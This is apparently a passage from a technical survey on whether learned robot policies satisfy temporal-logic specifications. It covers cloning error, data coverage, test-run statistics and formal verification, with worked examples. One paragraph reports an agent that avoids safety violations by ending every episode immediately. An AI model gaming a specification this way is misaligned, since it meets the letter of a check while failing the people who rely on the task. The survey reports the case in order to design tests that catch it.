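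The theorem does not cover diffusion policies or policies that execute several actions before observing the system again, and both did better in simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues. They also proved that ordinary cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread out enough around the demonstrator's usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* develops the ideas of executing several actions at a time and spreading out the demonstrations, but only the first can be used once the dataset is complete. If the system is unstable, error grows exponentially in the worst case for any method that learns only from demonstrations.

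Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that executing several actions at a time, known as action chunking, reduces compounding error. However, on 90 simulated manipulation tasks, a policy that chose single actions from an older observation did at least as well. Nobody has turned this into a bound on violations for a real robot.

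A low training loss does not by itself bound how often a robot fails. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) bounds failures by multiplying the loss on held-out data by a factor for how strongly the robot's low-level controller amplifies errors. Two robots could therefore run equally accurate clones and still break a rule at different rates.

### Whether the data cover the right behaviour

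Cloning theory compares the learner with its demonstrator. An offline RL method aims to beat the behaviour in its dataset, so it needs evidence about actions that the recorded policy may have taken only rarely. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure this with a coverage coefficient,

C* = the maximum over states s and actions a of d*(s,a) / μ(s,a),

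where d*(s,a) is the share of time the target policy spends taking action a in state s, and μ(s,a) is the share of the dataset with that pair. C* is 1 if the data come from the target policy itself.

Suppose the target policy follows the corridor from a through b and d to c, but no recorded run visited b and then c. The policy makes three moves, so each accounts for about a third of its time. If the move from d to c makes up 0.5% of the relabelled data, C* is at least 67. If that move is missing, C* is infinite, and no offline method can be sure of finding the route without further assumptions, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the data need to cover only one near-optimal policy, so they can leave out the rest of the building.

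The method that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse lowers the value of poorly covered actions, and its error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(C*/N) for N recorded steps. This guarantee is hard to use. With 1,000 states, a discount factor of 0.99 and C* = 10, coming within 10% of the highest possible score takes about a trillion recorded steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their lower bound shows that in the worst case any method needs at least about 90 million. A formula with several stages requires even more data, because each stage multiplies the number of states. A user also can't calculate C* from the dataset alone, since it depends on the policy the learner is trying to find.

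Large state spaces require a network that generalises between states, and good coverage may then not be enough to guarantee a good policy. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) constructs a problem with a coverage coefficient of at most 2 and only four candidate value functions, one of them correct. The first action leads to one of two large groups of states, and the learner must work out which action leads to which group from data that almost never repeat a state. The number of samples needed can grow with the square root of the number of states, so narrowing down the value function is not always enough to choose a good policy.

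### Requirements without a deadline

Some formulas are hard to learn to satisfy even when the learner can try any action. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) consider an agent in a good state with two actions and the formula "always stay in the good state". Suppose the first action never leaves that state, while the second leaves it with a probability of one in a million per step. Over an endless run, the first action is certain to satisfy the formula and the second is certain to violate it. Yet 10,000 recorded steps of the second action have a 99% chance of containing no exit, in which case the record doesn't distinguish it from the first.

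Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, extended this to every LTL formula whose outcome can stay open indefinitely. Their proof uses a pair of environments. In one, the first action leads to a goal with a small probability p at each step, and the second leads to a trap with the same probability. In the other, the actions are swapped. A learner that has seen no exit can only guess which environment it is in. To choose well with 95% confidence in both, it needs at least

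log(0.1) / log(1 − p)

steps. That is 2,302 steps for p = 0.001 and about 2.3 million for p = one in a million. Since the learner doesn't know p, no number of steps fixed in advance is enough. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) independently reached the same conclusion for safety formulas.

A deadline removes this obstacle. Over 100 steps, the slightly unsafe action in the first example has only a 0.01% chance of violating the formula, so mistaking it for the safe one hardly matters. Yang and colleagues proved that a formula is learnable in this sense if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is satisfied. STL formulas with finite time bounds meet this condition when a program checks them at discrete steps, but the office robot's instruction to keep returning to two rooms forever does not.

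However, the positive half of that theorem assumes the learner can explore. An offline learner may have no recordings of the second action, or only ones where it happened to turn out well, and a deadline doesn't supply the missing data. Most methods in this field use bounded formulas or fixed-length runs, so data coverage is usually the more pressing limit.

Other methods can make unbounded formulas learnable, but each changes the problem. Littman and colleagues give temporal operators a fixed chance of expiring at each step. If "always" has a 10% chance of expiring per step, it lasts about ten steps on average, and an exit probability of one in a million again makes almost no difference. A known lower limit on the environment's transition probabilities also helps. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) replaces that knowledge with a series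 of guesses, halving the assumed minimum each time. Its algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies, but a user can't tell when this has happened, and the algorithm needs a simulator to keep collecting data.

### What clean test runs can establish

Suppose a policy violates its formula with probability p in each run. The chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest violation rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

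p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean runs | Violation rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

At one minute per run, the last row requires about 50 hours of robot time without a single violation. Vincent and colleagues observe that robotics papers commonly use fewer than 50 runs. A single violation in 60 runs raises the limit from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

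*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of exact bound to decide whether a buyer should accept a policy whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret. The bound is useful for large cloned policies because it requires no knowledge of the network, the training data or the physics, but the runs must be independent and take place under identical conditions. Vincent and colleagues warn against continuing to test until enough runs have gone well, and against letting the light change as the sun sets. Choosing among several tested policies also weakens the guarantee. If a lab tests ten policies that each violate the formula in 4.9% of runs, there is about a 40% chance that at least one completes 60 runs without a violation. The lab should test its chosen policy again on fresh runs.

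The bound also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. If 1% of test runs are dark, a policy that always fails in the dark has a 55% chance of completing 60 runs without a failure. On a night shift it would fail every time, which would not contradict the bound. For a policy that takes formulas as input, the formulas are part of this mixture. Sixty runs without a violation on 60 random formulas limit the average violation rate, but the policy could still violate one particular formula in every run.

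GS and colleagues partly address this by repeating the test at many levels of sensor and actuator noise, then mapping where the policy is reliable enough. The map is useful for disturbances that resemble the added noise, but not for changes like the lab reorganisation that stopped the shirt-folding policy working.

### Proving something about a trained network

A proof can cover every starting state in a region, including those that tests don't sample. Manganaris and colleagues describe reachability analysis, which is often part of model checking and checks whether the system can ever enter a given state. Falsification searches for a run that violates the formula, so it can find faults but can't prove that there are none.

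For a robot with continuous positions, a verifier can track a whole set of states at once. For example, suppose a vehicle starts between positions 4 and 5 and must not pass 6. Its policy moves it by u = 0.5(5 − x), and wind adds at most 0.1 in either direction per step, so its new position is 0.5x + 2.5, plus or minus 0.1. After one step, every possible position lies between 4.4 and 5.1. Repeating the argument shows that the vehicle never passes 5.2, so it satisfies "always stay within 6" for as long as it runs, which no number of test runs could show.

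A real policy is a network with millions of parameters or more, and a verifier usually has to approximate it. Suppose the verifier records only the ranges of x (4 to 5) and u (0 to 0.5), and not how the two are connected. It then has to allow for positions from 3.9 to 5.6 after one step and from 3.5 to 6.25 after two, so the proof fails although the vehicle is safe. More careful methods keep track of such connections, but they need more computation as the network and the number of steps grow. Even the tiny diffusion models that Giacomarra and colleagues verified were slow to check.

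The proof also depends on the disturbance bound of 0.1, so the guarantee no longer applies if a gust moves the vehicle by 1.2. Vincent and colleagues note that formal methods usually put strict limits on both the policy and the environment model, and mostly deal with deterministic environments or bounded uncertainty. A proof is much harder for a camera-based policy, because the environment model would have to describe which images the robot can receive from each position.

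A good model of the system's dynamics can supply information that demonstrations can't. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that their exponential lower bound relies on the learner not knowing those dynamics. If engineers derive the model from physics and measure its errors separately, a proof can cover behaviour well outside the dataset. If they fit the model to the same recordings, it is least reliable where the recordings are sparse, so the coverage problem remains.

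### Satisfying the formula without meeting its purpose

Even with a perfect proof, a policy can satisfy the formula without doing what the user meant by it. One reason is measurement error. In Yang and colleagues' definitions, a classifier labels propositions as true or false in each state, and the formula applies to those labels. If the classifier fails to detect a person, a run can satisfy "never approach a person" while the robot drives straight at one. Detection errors also affect test results. If a monitor detects only 80% of violations, 60 clean runs leave a violation rate of up to 6.1%, compared with 4.9% for a perfect monitor.

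A specification may also omit requirements. GS and colleagues give the example of an agent that avoids all safety violations by ending every episode immediately. They therefore count a run as a failure if it breaks a constraint or doesn't achieve the goal. This test detects that agent's failure, but it can't detect violations of a requirement that nobody wrote down. A requirement can also be weaker than its name suggests. SDT's safety formulas, for example, let the robot leave the safe region briefly.

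An implication such as "whenever the conference room is busy, stay out" holds in every run where the room is never busy. If the room was busy in only 6 of 60 clean runs, only those 6 provide evidence about the rule, and the robot might still enter a busy room up to 39% of the time. A tester should report how often the condition occurred and arrange runs in which it occurs. Training can make the problem worse if the policy learns to avoid the condition, as the pouring robot partly did.

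These limits don't make a reward safer than a formula. Littman and colleagues describe an agent that must reach a goal without entering a bad state. One route always passes through a bad state for one step. The other avoids bad states 70% of the time, but otherwise traps the agent in one forever. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a reward of 1 for the goal, the agent never prefers the second route, whatever the penalty for bad states, even though only that route can do what the user asked. The formula "no bad state until the goal" ranks the two routes correctly. If a formula is wrong, a person can read it and find the mistake.

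### Settling the question for a particular use

The answer depends first on how many violations the user can tolerate. If a warehouse robot is allowed to break a spacing rule in 1% of runs, 299 clean runs under realistic conditions would be enough, without a proof. The rule's condition must arise in every run, and the testers must measure distances independently of the robot's cameras. Many current policies would fail this test quickly, since the best one in the Logic-VLA experiments violated familiar formulas in about 18% of runs.

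If the tolerable violation rate is one in a million, testing alone would take about three million runs without a violation, or nearly six years at a minute each. The user then needs a proof, and someone has to check whether its assumptions hold. For the vehicle above, engineers would have to find out how often the wind exceeds 0.1. This also requires statistics, but they can log wind for months without running the policy, and the same measurements can support proofs for other policies and formulas. The decisive check is to run the robot under the conditions the proof assumes, because a single violation would show that the model, the predicates or the proof is wrong. If the engineers can't state those conditions in a form they can measure, as with most policies that act on camera images today, the user has to rely on test results alone.
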